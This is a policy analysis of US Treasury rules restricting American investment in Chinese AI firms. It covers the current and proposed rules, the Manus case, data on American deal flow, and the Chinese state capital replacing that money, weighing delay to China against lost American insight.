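# Restricting US investment in foreign AI firms: how far it slows China and what it costs American insight

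## American investment in Chinese AI and the dispute over it

Outbound investment is investment by Americans or American companies in businesses abroad. The United States has generally left it unrestricted, and for years American venture funds, chip companies and share buyers put money into Chinese AI firms. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have prohibited some of these investments and required investors to notify the department of others. Supporters expect the restrictions to slow Chinese AI and the Chinese military's use of it. Critics answer that Americans who own part of a Chinese AI firm also learn about it, and that the United States loses this knowledge when it forbids the investment. The two sides disagree about which effect is larger.

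Some members of Congress had sought since 2016 to regulate outbound investment, but provisions to do so were dropped from a 2018 law after pressure from business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). On 9 August 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14105, which directed the Treasury to write rules for American investment in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in China. Those rules (Part 850 of the Treasury's regulations, "the current rules") took effect on 2 January 2025. On 18 December 2025 Congress gave the program a basis in statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. In April 2026 Chinese regulators told several of the country's technology firms to refuse American investment without government approval, according to Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment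 in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026). On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed a replacement for the current rules, Part 851 ("the proposed rules"), which would come close to a total ban on private American investment in Chinese AI developers. The Treasury is taking comments until 7 December 2026, and the COINS Act calls for a final version by 13 March 2027.

### How a venture investment works

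Venture capital is money invested in young private companies in return for shares. The investors usually also give advice and have some say in how the companies are run. Most venture capital passes through funds. A fund's managers, called general partners, raise a fixed sum from limited partners, such as pension funds and university endowments, which don't manage the fund. The managers choose the companies and typically have about ten years to invest the money, sell the holdings and return the proceeds. They keep a yearly fee and a share of the profit.

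A young company raises money in rounds, starting with a small "seed" round and moving on to larger ones named by letter (Series A, Series B and so on). In each round one investor, the lead, negotiates the price and terms, and others join on much the same terms. Suppose the founders and the lead agree that a firm is worth $80 million before the round, and investors put in $20 million. The firm is then worth $100 million and the new investors own 20% of it. Because the firm creates new shares for them, everyone else's stake shrinks by a fifth, so a founder with 30% now has 24%. The firm spends the cash, and an AI developer spends it mostly on researchers and computing power.

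Shares in a private company come with contract rights, which matter more to the dispute than the size of the stake. The lead investor often takes a seat on the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, approves budgets and votes on any sale of the firm. A smaller investor may get an observer's seat, which lets it attend board meetings but not vote. Investors also commonly negotiate rights to information, such as regular accounts, the annual budget and sometimes permission to inspect the books and question the managers. In return they usually promise confidentiality. They profit only when they sell their shares to a buyer of the whole company, to another investor, or on the stock market after the company lists.

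Two $10 million investments may look the same in an investment database, but how much each investor can help the firm and learn about it depends on the investor's role. A director appointed by a fund hears about product plans, important hires and problems with chip supply, and can help the firm find customers or a chief scientist. A limited partner in that fund gets a periodic report listing the fund's companies and the estimated value of each holding.

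### How American money reaches a Chinese AI firm

The classic route for American investment is a dollar fund, which raises and invests US dollars, while purely domestic Chinese funds use renminbi. Its manager may be an American firm, the Chinese arm of one, or a Chinese firm with American limited partners. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), a bipartisan congressional panel, investigated five American venture firms: GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia Capital China and Walden International. It found that they had given Chinese technology companies expertise and other benefits as well as money. The manager's nationality also matters legally, because the Treasury's 2024 draft rules clearly covered funds with an American general partner but only some American limited partners in funds with foreign managers, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues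 Proposed Regulations Prohibiting Certain US Investment In Chinese Technology Companies* (2024).

US investment seldom goes directly to the company that employs the engineers. Founders who want foreign money commonly set up a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which sells shares to the foreign investors. The holding company owns a Hong Kong company, which owns a subsidiary on the mainland. Where Chinese law limits foreign ownership, as it does in many internet services, the subsidiary controls the operating business through contracts instead of shares. So the investor holds Cayman shares while the staff, data and customers are in China. A restriction based only on place of registration would be easy to escape, and the problem has already come up. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the Treasury struggled to justify its review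 of an investment by the American venture firm Benchmark in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved its legal home to Singapore.

Large companies also invest, often for reasons other than the return. A chip maker that owns part of an AI start-up may gain a customer and learn early what its customers will want. Qualcomm Ventures took part in 13 investments in Chinese AI firms between 2015 and 2021 and Intel Capital in 11, according to the South China Morning Post's *US investors poured billions into Chinese AI firms*. American companies build research centers and form joint ventures in China too, and some invest through subsidiaries. In July 2026 the Treasury fined one company $200,000 for failing to report a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics firm (Associated Press, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, ABC News, 2026).

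Two further routes involve existing shares. In one, called a secondary sale, an American buys private shares from an early backer or an employee. The cash goes to the seller, but the company benefits indirectly because employees value share-based pay more when they can sell their shares. Chinese officials evidently think such sales matter. In April 2026 Reuters (2026), relaying Bloomberg's report, said that regulators had decided on limits for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, that included secondary sales.

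The other route is the stock market, where anyone can buy listed shares. Most such purchases also move cash from one shareholder to another, except when the company itself sells new shares. The buyer gets public filings and no private access. The current rules exempt listed shares, and the proposed rules would too. As a result, the wider ban would fall mainly on private, venture and pre-listing deals and on investments that carry governance rights, according to the National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). These deals bring an American investor close enough to a Chinese firm to both help it and learn from it, for example through a board seat, so a ban meant to stop the help tends to end the learning as well.

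### Delay and visibility

Delay is how many months later China reaches a given AI or military capability because of the restrictions. It is hard to measure, partly because American export controls on advanced chips and Beijing's own limits on foreign money also hold Chinese firms back. Delay counts only the gap between China's actual progress and the progress it would have made without the investment restrictions, which nobody can observe. An estimate must also specify the capability, since a start-up might release its chatbot six months late while a drone program that uses none of its software loses no time.

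Visibility is what Americans, especially the US government, know about Chinese AI and its military uses, including which firms are ahead, what they can build, and who their customers are. In *Outbound Investment Controls*, Schneider and Hauser (2023) interviewed Emily Benson, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. She argued that as the two countries separate in high technology, Washington loses the data it needs to judge where America leads and where China may be pulling ahead.

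The delay from an investment ban can be measured in months, but the insight that investment provides has no such unit, and its value depends on how people use it. Insight that stays with a fund manager in California may do nothing for national security. If it tells officials which Chinese firm to put under export controls, it may also delay China, perhaps for longer than the investment ban would have. Officials could roughly compare the two by estimating how many months of delay a piece of knowledge is worth, but the answer differs from case to case. Lost knowledge is also hard to notice, because officials who never hear of a breakthrough do not know that an investor could have told them.

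### The case for restriction

The argument for restricting investment has four premises.

1. American investors supply Chinese AI firms with something useful, either money or know-how (advice, contacts, help with hiring, credibility).
2. Other investors cannot easily replace it.
3. Losing it slows the firms.
4. Slowing the firms slows the Chinese military.

Officials have put most of their effort into the first premise. The U.S. Treasury reasoned in *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the published text of the current rules, that American investments are often worth more than their cash because of the "intangible benefits" that accompany them. These include standing and prominence, managerial help, access to networks of investors and skilled people, access to markets, and easier access to further financing. According to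 KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*, an American backer acts as a stamp of approval that draws in other investors, Chinese and foreign, especially for firms that do not yet have a product to show.

Another motive for restricting investment is to protect export controls. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, the other guest in Schneider and Hauser's interview, said that before the executive order an American could not sell China an advanced chip or the software to design one, but could invest in a Chinese company that was trying to make them. Over time, American capital might help China do without American products, which would make the export controls ineffective.

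Chorzempa was much less sure of the second premise. He took money to be largely interchangeable, so the premise depended on know-how, and he had not seen a rigorous argument that American know-how gave Chinese firms a large boost. A Chinese venture capitalist who had trained for years at an American firm might offer nearly the same know-how. Schneider replied that the most sought-after Chinese firms kept letting American investors into their rounds, and presumably had a reason. That is fair evidence that they preferred American investors, but it shows little about how much their second choice would have slowed them, which the third premise depends on.

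To support the fourth premise, the Treasury cited the Chinese state's efforts to direct companies toward security goals and compel them to hand technology to its military and intelligence services. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". But even if Beijing can take whatever a firm makes, the army's progress may depend more on its own purchasing, testing and training than on how fast a start-up improves its models.

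### The case for openness

Opponents of broad restrictions rely on four premises as well.

1. American investors learn things about Chinese AI that matter.
2. The knowledge reaches people who can use it.
3. Other sources do not supply it.
4. Losing it costs the United States more than the delay gains.

In Chorzempa's account, Patrick McHenry, the Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee in 2023, defended the first premise by noting that the United States keeps Chinese citizens off the boards of sensitive American firms for fear of what they would learn. He argued that if that fear is sound, Americans on Chinese boards should learn things too, and banning them protects China from the same kind of security risk.

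The comparison works better for the first premise than for the second. According to the Treasury, the Chinese government can compel private parties to share technology with its security services. An American director has no general duty to brief Washington and has usually promised the company confidentiality. Requiring investors to notify the Treasury of deals gives Washington some information. Benson read the Treasury's original plan, which asked investors to file within 30 days of closing a deal, as a sign that the department wanted data. In the program's first 21 months, the Treasury received about 100 notifications of semiconductor and AI investments from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). But a filing describes the deal, and a director learns most of what they know about the company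 in the years after it.

Chorzempa also cited a precedent from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The agency once opposed the sale of digital telephone equipment to China because analog lines were easier to tap. When it concluded that China would buy digital equipment from someone else anyway, it wanted American companies to make the sale, since it would then know what was in the network. The parallel with investment is loose, because the American seller had built the equipment, while an investor sees only what a company chooses to show. But the agency's reversal depended on whether China had another supplier, and the same question is central to the dispute over investment. A ban gains little delay and still ends American access if other investors readily replace American money and know-how, but the case for it is much better if they cannot.

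Each case depends on all of its premises being true. Someone who gave each of four independent premises a 70% chance should put the chance that all four are true at about 24%. If one case fails, the other may fail too, since American investors may contribute little to Chinese AI and also tell Washington little about it. Costs to American business are a third consideration. According to the Congressional Research Service, some business groups fear that foreign firms will take whatever market share Americans lose in China.

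## What is banned, what must be reported and what is allowed

The Treasury's program prohibits some deals and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others. A prohibition denies the Chinese firm American money and advice, but it also keeps the American investor from seeing the firm from inside. A notification requirement lets the deal go ahead, so the firm gets the money and the US government gets some information from the investor's report. The current rules for Chinese AI use both measures, while the proposed rules would use only prohibition.

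President Biden's Executive Order 14105 called for banning American investment only in technologies that pose a "particularly acute" threat because they could significantly advance a rival's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. For technologies that "may contribute" to the threat, it called for notification. When the U.S. Treasury issued the final version of the current rules, it expected officials to use the filings to learn the volume and nature of American deals, identify trends in the flow of capital, and inform later decisions about what to prohibit.

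### How the rules apply to a deal

The rules apply only when the investor, the Chinese business and the type of deal all fit their definitions. The investor must be a "U.S. person", which means an American citizen or permanent resident, a company organized under American law, or anyone in the United States (U.S. Treasury, 2024). American companies must also prevent foreign businesses they control from making prohibited investments, and must report any notifiable investments those businesses make. An American partner in a Hong Kong fund may not approve a deal that would be illegal for an American fund, but may abstain and let colleagues decide.

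The rules cover a deal only if it involves a "covered foreign person", a business that has ties to China, Hong Kong or Macau and works on a listed technology. A company has such ties if it is incorporated, headquartered or managed there, or if Chinese citizens or companies hold at least half of its shares, its votes or the voting power of its board. The definition also includes some holding companies elsewhere. For example, a Cayman company is a covered foreign person if it has a stake in a mainland AI developer, or directs it by contract, and gets more than half of its revenue or profit from that developer.

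Buying shares is the most common type of covered deal. The rules apply whether the seller is the company or an earlier investor, so they include the secondary sales described above. They also cover convertible notes, loans that give the lender a share of profits or a right to appoint directors, joint ventures, new operations in China, and some stakes in foreign funds. They do not cover ordinary bank loans.

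No official approves these deals in advance. The Congressional Research Service contrasts the program with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies case by case. Under the outbound rules, investors must classify each deal themselves after a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", which in practice means questioning the company, asking for contractual assurances and searching public and commercial databases. If investors avoid finding out relevant facts, the Treasury can treat them as having known those facts. Violators can be fined up to $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the deal, whichever is larger, and the Treasury can force them to sell the investment.

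A notification is due within 30 days after the deal closes. It gives the price, the investor's shares and board seats, the names of the Chinese company's officers and directors, its ownership chart, and what the investor knows about who uses its products and for what. Investors must also keep their pitch decks, contracts and background research for ten years and hand them over if the Treasury asks. These papers probably contain more information than the notification, but officials will see them only if they know enough to ask.

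### Three tiers for AI under the current rules

The current rules sort Chinese AI developers by what their systems are for and by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. People often use training compute as a rough measure of a model's power.

Americans may not invest in a firm that develops an AI system exclusively for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or that intends its system for such a use. Military use includes weapons targeting, combat simulation and logistics. The rules also prohibit investment in a firm that develops any system trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, whatever its purpose. The limit is 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

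Investors may make some deals that fall short of the prohibition, but they must report them. The reporting rule covers any system trained with more than 10^23 operations. It also covers systems of any size that the firm intends for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (breaking into a computer system to find its weaknesses) or the control of robots, as well as systems designed for military or surveillance use among other uses, provided the firm does not intend to sell them for those purposes. A reportable deal becomes prohibited if the Chinese firm is on certain government blacklists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List.

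All other investments are allowed, and the investor does not have to notify the Treasury. An example is investing in a firm that trains a small model for tutoring or customer service.

The general threshold for a ban, 10^25 operations, is 100 times the threshold for reporting, 10^23. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations per second. A thousand such chips would reach the reporting threshold in a little over a day, which a modest start-up could afford. Reaching the ban threshold would take ten thousand chips about twelve days, and few firms have that many. An American fund could therefore buy shares in a Chinese lab whose largest model took 3 × 10^24 operations, but it would have to report the deal. If the lab's next model took 2 × 10^25, the fund could not invest in the following round.

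The current rules define an "AI system" broadly enough to include any application that runs on a model, but a firm counts as the developer of such an application only if it designs or substantively modifies the underlying model. US investment in a company that pays for access to another firm's model and writes software around it is therefore usually neither banned nor reportable. Exempting such companies made sense when the rules appeared in 2024, since most of the technical difficulty lay in the model. It makes less obvious sense for companies building AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, because much of what an agent can do depends on the software around the model.

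### The proposed ban

The COINS Act moved the program's legal basis from a presidential declaration of emergency to the Defense Production Act. It added high-performance computing and hypersonic systems to the three sectors in the executive order, which were chips, AI and quantum technology, and let the Treasury add more, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). The Treasury has proposed adding biotechnology. The list of countries now includes Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, although existing sanctions already block most American investment there.

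For AI, the proposed rules would remove all three tiers. An American could not make a covered investment in a covered foreign person that develops any AI system, whatever the system's power or purpose. The proposal calls these systems "super intelligence" or "SI" systems. That label comes from Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, which, according to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), requires agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" in certain documents. The label does not limit the ban to powerful models, so software that predicts which customers will cancel a subscription would also be an SI system.

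The Treasury gave two reasons. The first is that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". Training compute was always an indirect measure of capability. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations, so a threshold fixed in 2024 lets through stronger models every year. The second is that end uses have become "more challenging to isolate". A firm may sell the same vision system to a warehouse and a police department, and an investor deciding whether a deal is legal can't know which customers will come later.

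Both reasons count against the old thresholds, but neither settles what should replace them. If officials can't tell dangerous AI firms from harmless ones, they could prohibit investment in all of them or require a report on every deal. The Treasury chose prohibition, though Congress did not require it. As the National Law Review points out, the Act authorizes the department to set technical parameters for both prohibited and notifiable AI. The department "particularly welcomes feedback" on its approach and on alternatives.

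The ban also depends on a wider meaning of "develop". Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) explains that a company would count as a developer if it did anything to "enhance or extend" a third party's system. The Treasury's example is an agentic harness, the software that lets a model use tools, remember earlier steps and work through a task. Steptoe's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Outbound Investment Restrictions Under The COINS Act* (2026) calls this a material expansion, since at present only work on the model itself counts. Robots, self-driving vehicles and drones that run on AI are also SI systems. A parent company that supplies only "high-level oversight" or "strategic planning" for an affiliate's AI work could be a developer too. A company could still use and even fine-tune an off-the-shelf system for its own internal, non-commercial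 purposes without counting as a developer. Holland & Knight expect the ban to reach most China-based companies that sell a product with AI in it.

As a result, American investors would no longer have to report lawful AI deals, unless they discovered after closing that a company develops AI. They would then have 30 days to inform the Treasury, as now. They would still have to report some deals in chips, computer interconnects and hypersonic components.

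### What remains allowed

Most of the exceptions would carry over from the current rules. Americans may buy shares listed on an exchange in any country, as well as shares in mutual funds and other investment companies registered with American securities regulators. All American investors can therefore buy shares in a Chinese AI firm once it is listed, even if it was closed to them while private. The proposed rules would also let American banks that underwrite a stock market listing hold the new shares temporarily, which would make it easier for the firm to list.

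Stakes in funds have their own exception. An American fund is a U.S. person, so the fund must obey the rules. A limited partner in a foreign fund may commit up to $2 million, counting the fund's co-investment vehicles, whatever the fund then buys. To commit more, it needs a binding promise that the fund won't use its money for a restricted deal. A university endowment could put $1.5 million into a Singapore fund that invests in a Chinese model developer, and would learn little more than the value of its holding. The law firm Holland & Knight warns, however, that joining a fund that already owns restricted stakes may count as an indirect investment in them.

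Investors lose the exceptions for listed shares and fund stakes if they gain rights beyond standard minority protections. An American may buy 1% of a Chinese AI company on the stock exchange, but the purchase becomes a covered deal if the company gives the buyer a board seat. Investors may keep some defensive powers, such as a veto over the sale of all the company's assets.

Other exceptions affect fewer people. An American company may buy out every Chinese owner of a business, provided the business is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards. The Treasury may exempt a deal in the national interest. According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), authorized intelligence activities would also be exempt, so the government could still place an investor in a Chinese firm to learn about it. This option is narrow because the investor would have to hide the connection to an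 intelligence agency from the firm and from Beijing.

The COINS Act created an exception for small deals and left the Treasury to define it, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The Treasury has proposed a limit of $50,000, added up over the preceding 12 months. Holland & Knight and the second National Law Review article both report that the exception covers only notifiable deals. On this description, it would not help anyone investing in AI, because every covered AI deal would be prohibited, but it would help someone who buys a small stake in a maker of ordinary chips. Kelley Drye's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Rule On U.S. Outbound Investment* (2026) is less specific. It lists the exception without this restriction, so a reader could wrongly conclude that an American may put $40,000 into a Chinese AI start-up.

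### Four deals under both sets of rules

The table shows how the two sets of rules apply to four purchases by an American. In each case, the company is based in China, is not on any government blacklist, and makes products with no military or surveillance use.

| Deal | Current rules | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million for shares in a private lab that trained a model with more than 10^25 operations | Banned | Banned |
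| $5 million for shares in a private start-up whose agent runs on another firm's unmodified model | Allowed, no report | Banned |
| $40,000 for shares in a private firm that develops AI to control robots | Allowed, with a report | Banned, because the $50,000 exception covers only notifiable deals |
| Shares of a listed AI firm, bought on an exchange with no special rights | Allowed, no report | Allowed, no report |

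The proposed rules would change nothing for the large lab, because Americans have not been allowed to buy into such firms privately since January 2025. Any further delay to China, and any further loss of American insight, would have to come from restricting investment in firms below the old limit, companies that build on other firms' models, and makers of robots and other AI-driven machines.

The agent start-up would go directly from the free tier to the banned one. Because the current rules don't require investors to report such deals, the Treasury has not been collecting filings that would show how much American money these firms take or what they do with it. Under the order's original plan, officials would learn from notifications before deciding what to ban, but that did not happen for this group. Officials may know about these firms from other sources, and the Treasury also watches for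 deals that investors failed to report.

The program's first fine was over a deal like the robotics stake, an investment of $92,500. Current rules have no minimum size, so even a $40,000 purchase needs a filing. Rhodium Group notes that the current rules refer to the control of robotic systems without defining it, which left investors to guess whether it included, for example, a delivery vehicle's navigation software. The proposed definition covers all of it.

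### Manus

The case of Manus, a general-purpose AI agent from a start-up with Chinese founders, shows that a firm could fall outside the current definitions and still concern the Treasury. In spring 2025 Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm, led a $75 million investment in the company. Semafor reported that May that the Treasury was examining the deal. Benchmark's lawyers had cleared it because Manus built on other companies' models and did not train its own, and because it was a Cayman Islands company and so, in their view, not Chinese.

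The text of the current rules supports the argument about models well. A company that sells a product built on a third party's model counts as a developer only if it substantively modifies the model. An investor would have had to find out whether Manus had done so, for example by fine-tuning a model for its paying customers, because the allowance for fine-tuning covers only internal, non-commercial use. Even if Manus had modified a model, the deal would have been reportable only if the system also met one of the tests for training compute or purpose. A general-purpose assistant that plans trips and writes reports has none of the listed purposes.

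The Cayman argument is weaker. Registration is one of several tests, and a Cayman company still has Chinese ties if its managers run it from China or if Chinese citizens hold at least half of its shares, votes or board voting power. So the answer depended on facts that Benchmark could check but outsiders could not, such as where the chief executive worked and how the shares and board seats were divided after the round.

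The Treasury had trouble justifying its review of an American fund's investment in Manus once the company had moved from China to Singapore. A move after the deal shouldn't decide the matter on its own, because the current rules judge investors by what they knew, or could have found out, when they invested. But it weakened the practical case for pursuing the fund.

At the end of 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. The American rules posed little obstacle because the buyout exception permits an American company to acquire all of the Chinese owners' interests if the business has no covered ties afterwards. The proposed rules would keep that exception. Beijing, however, ordered the parties to undo the sale.

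Washington questioned an American fund's minority stake in Manus because the investment might help a Chinese firm, whereas Beijing objected to the sale of Manus because China would lose the firm. Beijing's reaction is evidence against treating every American investment in a Chinese-founded company as a gain for China. Manus took American money and then moved its base out of China, and an American company nearly bought it. One case isn't enough to tell how often that would happen, and most Chinese AI firms stay in China.

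Under the proposed rules, Benchmark's lawyers would find it much harder to justify the Manus investment. An agent product is close to the Treasury's example of something that enhances or extends a third party's model, so Manus would count as a developer. Its Cayman registration would also matter less, because the proposal widens "principal place of business" to include the place where a company carries on its main activities. Rhodium Group read this change as probably intended to prevent a "Manus 2.0".

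That wording would cover a company with a Singapore address and engineers in Wuhan. It would do less about a company that had really moved its staff, so the proposal includes a control test. At present, private Chinese citizens and companies count only if they hold at least half of a company's shares, votes or board voting power. The power to direct management by other means, such as a contract, counts only when the Chinese government holds it. The proposed test would cover any company that a Chinese citizen or business can direct, whether by votes, contract or other means. For example, a Singapore start-up's Chinese founders might have 30% of the shares and votes and two of the five board seats, but also a contract that lets them direct its management. The current rules might not cover the start-up if it had no other Chinese ties. The proposal would cover it because of the founders' control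 alone, even if it had no office in China.

This closes a gap, but it also covers founders who want to leave China. A Chinese engineer who starts an AI company in Singapore and keeps both Chinese citizenship and control of the company could not raise private money from American funds unless an exception applied. The Treasury could narrow the control test in the final version, for instance by considering where the technology goes as well as who directs the company.

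### From proposal to final rule

Once comments close on 7 December 2026, the Treasury will have 96 days until the statutory deadline of 13 March 2027. The final rules will specify when they take effect. The Treasury published its previous rules on 15 November 2024, and they took effect seven weeks later.

Until then the current rules, including the three tiers for AI, govern every new deal. An investor who buys into an agent start-up in January 2027 needs no permission and files no report, so the weeks before the change may bring a rush of deals. The Treasury has offered to let parties to a specific deal with a binding document ask, after the change, whether it considers the deal prohibited. Its answer would bind nobody, and it could decline to give one.

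The proposed rules would not apply to earlier investments. American funds could keep the shares and board seats they already hold in Chinese AI firms, and continue to learn from them. But Steptoe notes that the rules would cover follow-on investments made after the starting date, unless a fund had already committed to them. If an American fund owned 10% of a Chinese robotics company, and the company sold new shares equal to a fifth of the enlarged total, the fund could not buy any and its stake would fall to 8%. After several rounds its stake might be too small to keep its director, so American access to these firms would shrink gradually after the ban began.

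## How much American money is denied and who replaces it

When a ban keeps an American fund out of a Chinese AI firm's next funding round, the firm has less to spend on researchers and chips only if no other investor, such as a fund in Shenzhen, buys the shares on the same terms. The loss of money is easier to study than the loss of know-how, because commercial databases record funding rounds and nobody records the advice investors give.

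### Gross and net denial

Gross denial is the money that Americans would have invested in Chinese AI firms over some period but did not invest because of the US rules. Replacement is the share of that money that other investors make up. Net denial is what the firms lose in the end:

net denial = gross denial × (1 − replacement)

If the rules keep Americans from investing $2 billion in a given year, and other investors put in an extra $1.5 billion as a result, replacement is 75% and net denial is $2 billion × 0.25, or $500 million. If replacement were 90%, net denial would be $200 million. Replacement can exceed 100%. If Beijing responded to a ban by adding more money than the Americans would have invested, net denial would be negative, and Chinese firms would have more money than without the ban.

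Nobody can observe gross denial or replacement directly, because both depend on what investors would have done without the rules. American investment in Chinese AI has fallen steeply, but only the part of the fall that the rules caused is gross denial. Chinese state investment has risen, and replacement is the amount by which it exceeds what the state would have spent had the Americans stayed.

### CSET's count of American deals

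The most widely used figures come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which published them in 2023. CSET searched Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up funding, for investments in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. It found that 167 US investors took part in 401 of the 2,299 deals recorded, or 17%. Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, which was 37% of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised.

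The $40.2 billion is the full value of the rounds Americans joined, including money from Chinese and other investors. CSET said it did not know how much came from the Americans. If they supplied a quarter of it, they invested about $10 billion over seven years, or 9% of what Chinese AI companies raised. If they supplied half, they invested about $20 billion, or 18%. Rounds with an American investor averaged about $100 million, compared with about $37 million for the others. Large rounds usually have many investors, so the lower estimate is more plausible.

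So at most $40.2 billion of the money in those 401 deals was American, though some American money probably lies outside them. Crunchbase misses unannounced deals, and it may list a Chinese fund that invests an American pension fund's money simply as a Chinese investor.

PitchBook, which sells data on private investment, has also counted Chinese AI deals with American participants. The yearly figures in *Examining US Investments in China*, by its analysts Navas and Gao (2023), add up to $37.0 billion for 2015 to 2021. That is close to CSET's total, but it comes from 924 deals instead of 401. Navas and Gao counted firms with an American parent or with secondary offices in China as American investors, which may explain part of the difference in deal counts.

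A narrow definition of AI changes the answer much more. Bauerle Danzman (2024), in *Statement for the Record before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, also used PitchBook data, but only for a short list of sensitive technologies such as generative AI, quantum computing and swarm AI, which coordinates many machines. Outside semiconductors, she found only about $700 million of US investment in these fields in 2020. Navas and Gao's figure for AI deals with American participants that year was $9.9 billion. The proposed rules would cover nearly all AI, so the broad count is closer to what they would restrict, while the narrow one is closer to the technologies that prompted the original order.

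### Why American investors left

Wang, who interviewed investors and start-up employees in China, reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* (2026) that rounds with foreign investors made up 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture deals in 2018 and roughly 20% in 2023. Dollar funds raised nearly 14% of new Chinese venture money in 2021 but barely 1% by early 2025.

For AI alone, the table compares Navas and Gao's figures with the totals in a later PitchBook note by Tng and George (2026), *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market*. The comparison is rough because the two columns come from different editions of the database.

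| Year | All Chinese AI venture deals ($ billion) | Deals with an American participant ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 17.9 | 7.6 |
| 2019 | 10.6 | 2.8 |
| 2020 | 16.5 | 9.9 |
| 2021 | 23.3 | 8.5 |
| 2022 | 12.1 | 2.6 |
| 2023 | 7.8 | 0.3 (to 12 July) |
| 2024 | 11.0 | no comparable figure |
| 2025 | 10.5 | no comparable figure |
| 2026 (to 12 April) | 9.1 | no comparable figure |

The value of AI deals involving American investors fell by 69% between 2021 and 2022. Most of the decline therefore came before the August 2023 executive order, and well before any American investor faced a legal limit on these deals.

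Beijing had by then given investors good reasons to leave. In 2021 Chinese regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) and pursued other internet companies. When the ride-hailing company DiDi listed in New York, they opened a security investigation and had its apps removed from app stores. DiDi later left the exchange. Washington also made New York less attractive by passing a law that could expel Chinese companies over an auditing dispute. About 18 Chinese start-ups a year listed on US exchanges between 2018 and 2021, according to Navas and Gao, but only three did in 2022.

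Venture funds earn their profit by selling their stakes, so being able to sell matters more to them than almost anything else. Navas and Gao put stock market listings of venture-backed Chinese companies, on mainland, Hong Kong and US exchanges together, at $161 billion in 2021 and $14 billion in 2022. Economic growth also slowed and borders closed during the pandemic, so many funds would have stopped investing even without a new rule from Washington.

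Investors from other countries also pulled back. Bauerle Danzman reports that announced greenfield investment in China from all countries (new factories, offices and other operations built by foreign companies) fell from about $120 billion in 2018 to less than $20 billion in 2022. Most of those investors faced no outbound rules. Arnold (2021), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, noted an earlier decline and attributed it to concern about inflated valuations, the growth of China's own capital markets and state money that displaced foreign money, among other causes.

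Still, investors can respond to a rule before it exists. Senators circulated a draft law on outbound investment in 2021, and by July 2023 a congressional panel was investigating American venture firms over Chinese AI deals. Wang says that after the 2023 order, but well before the rules took effect, many international firms split off their Chinese businesses, shrank them or left China. Some of the fall in 2022 and 2023 may have been a response to expected restrictions, but nobody has separated that response from the effect of the crackdown.

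Whether American investors have withdrawn from China depends on which firms count as American. The Wire China's *Nothing Ventured* (2023), citing the data company Preqin, reported that American venture and private equity firms raised no new China-focused funds in 2022. Navas and Gao recorded $11.0 billion raised by US-headquartered firms for Chinese venture funds that year, the most in their series, but their total included HongShan, formerly Sequoia Capital China. Without HongShan and Sequoia, they found a fairly steady decline since 2018.

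The rules probably deny more money now than they did at first. In 2023 and 2024 few American investors wanted to buy into Chinese start-ups, so a ban would have stopped little investment. Since then the best Chinese AI firms have become far more attractive. According to PitchBook, Moonshot AI, the Beijing lab that makes the Kimi models, was valued at $2.5 billion in a February 2024 round and $10 billion in a January 2026 round. Some American funds would presumably have joined the later round if they could. The gross amount denied depends on American interest in China, so an estimate based on 2023 and 2024 would understate the effect of a ban in 2027.

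### State money and other replacements

Chinese state investors have moved into AI on a large scale. Tng and George found that government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, about one in seven of that year's AI deals. Wang reports that state-owned capital made up 82% of limited partners' new contributions to Chinese venture funds in 2024. PitchBook analysts Tan, Tng and George (2026) found in *2026 APAC Private Capital Outlook* that renminbi funds raised about 90% of new money in China in the first half of 2026.

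Much of the state's money passes through government guidance funds, which invest in industries the state favors. According to Arnold, the government sponsor typically provides 20–30% of a fund's capital and raises the rest from state companies, banks, corporations and private investors. It may offer to absorb part of their losses to attract them. According to Wang, capital committed to all guidance funds reached 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) by the end of 2024, and nearly a quarter of their investment between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms. The central government added a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) fund for AI in January 2025 and a 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) venture fund later that year.

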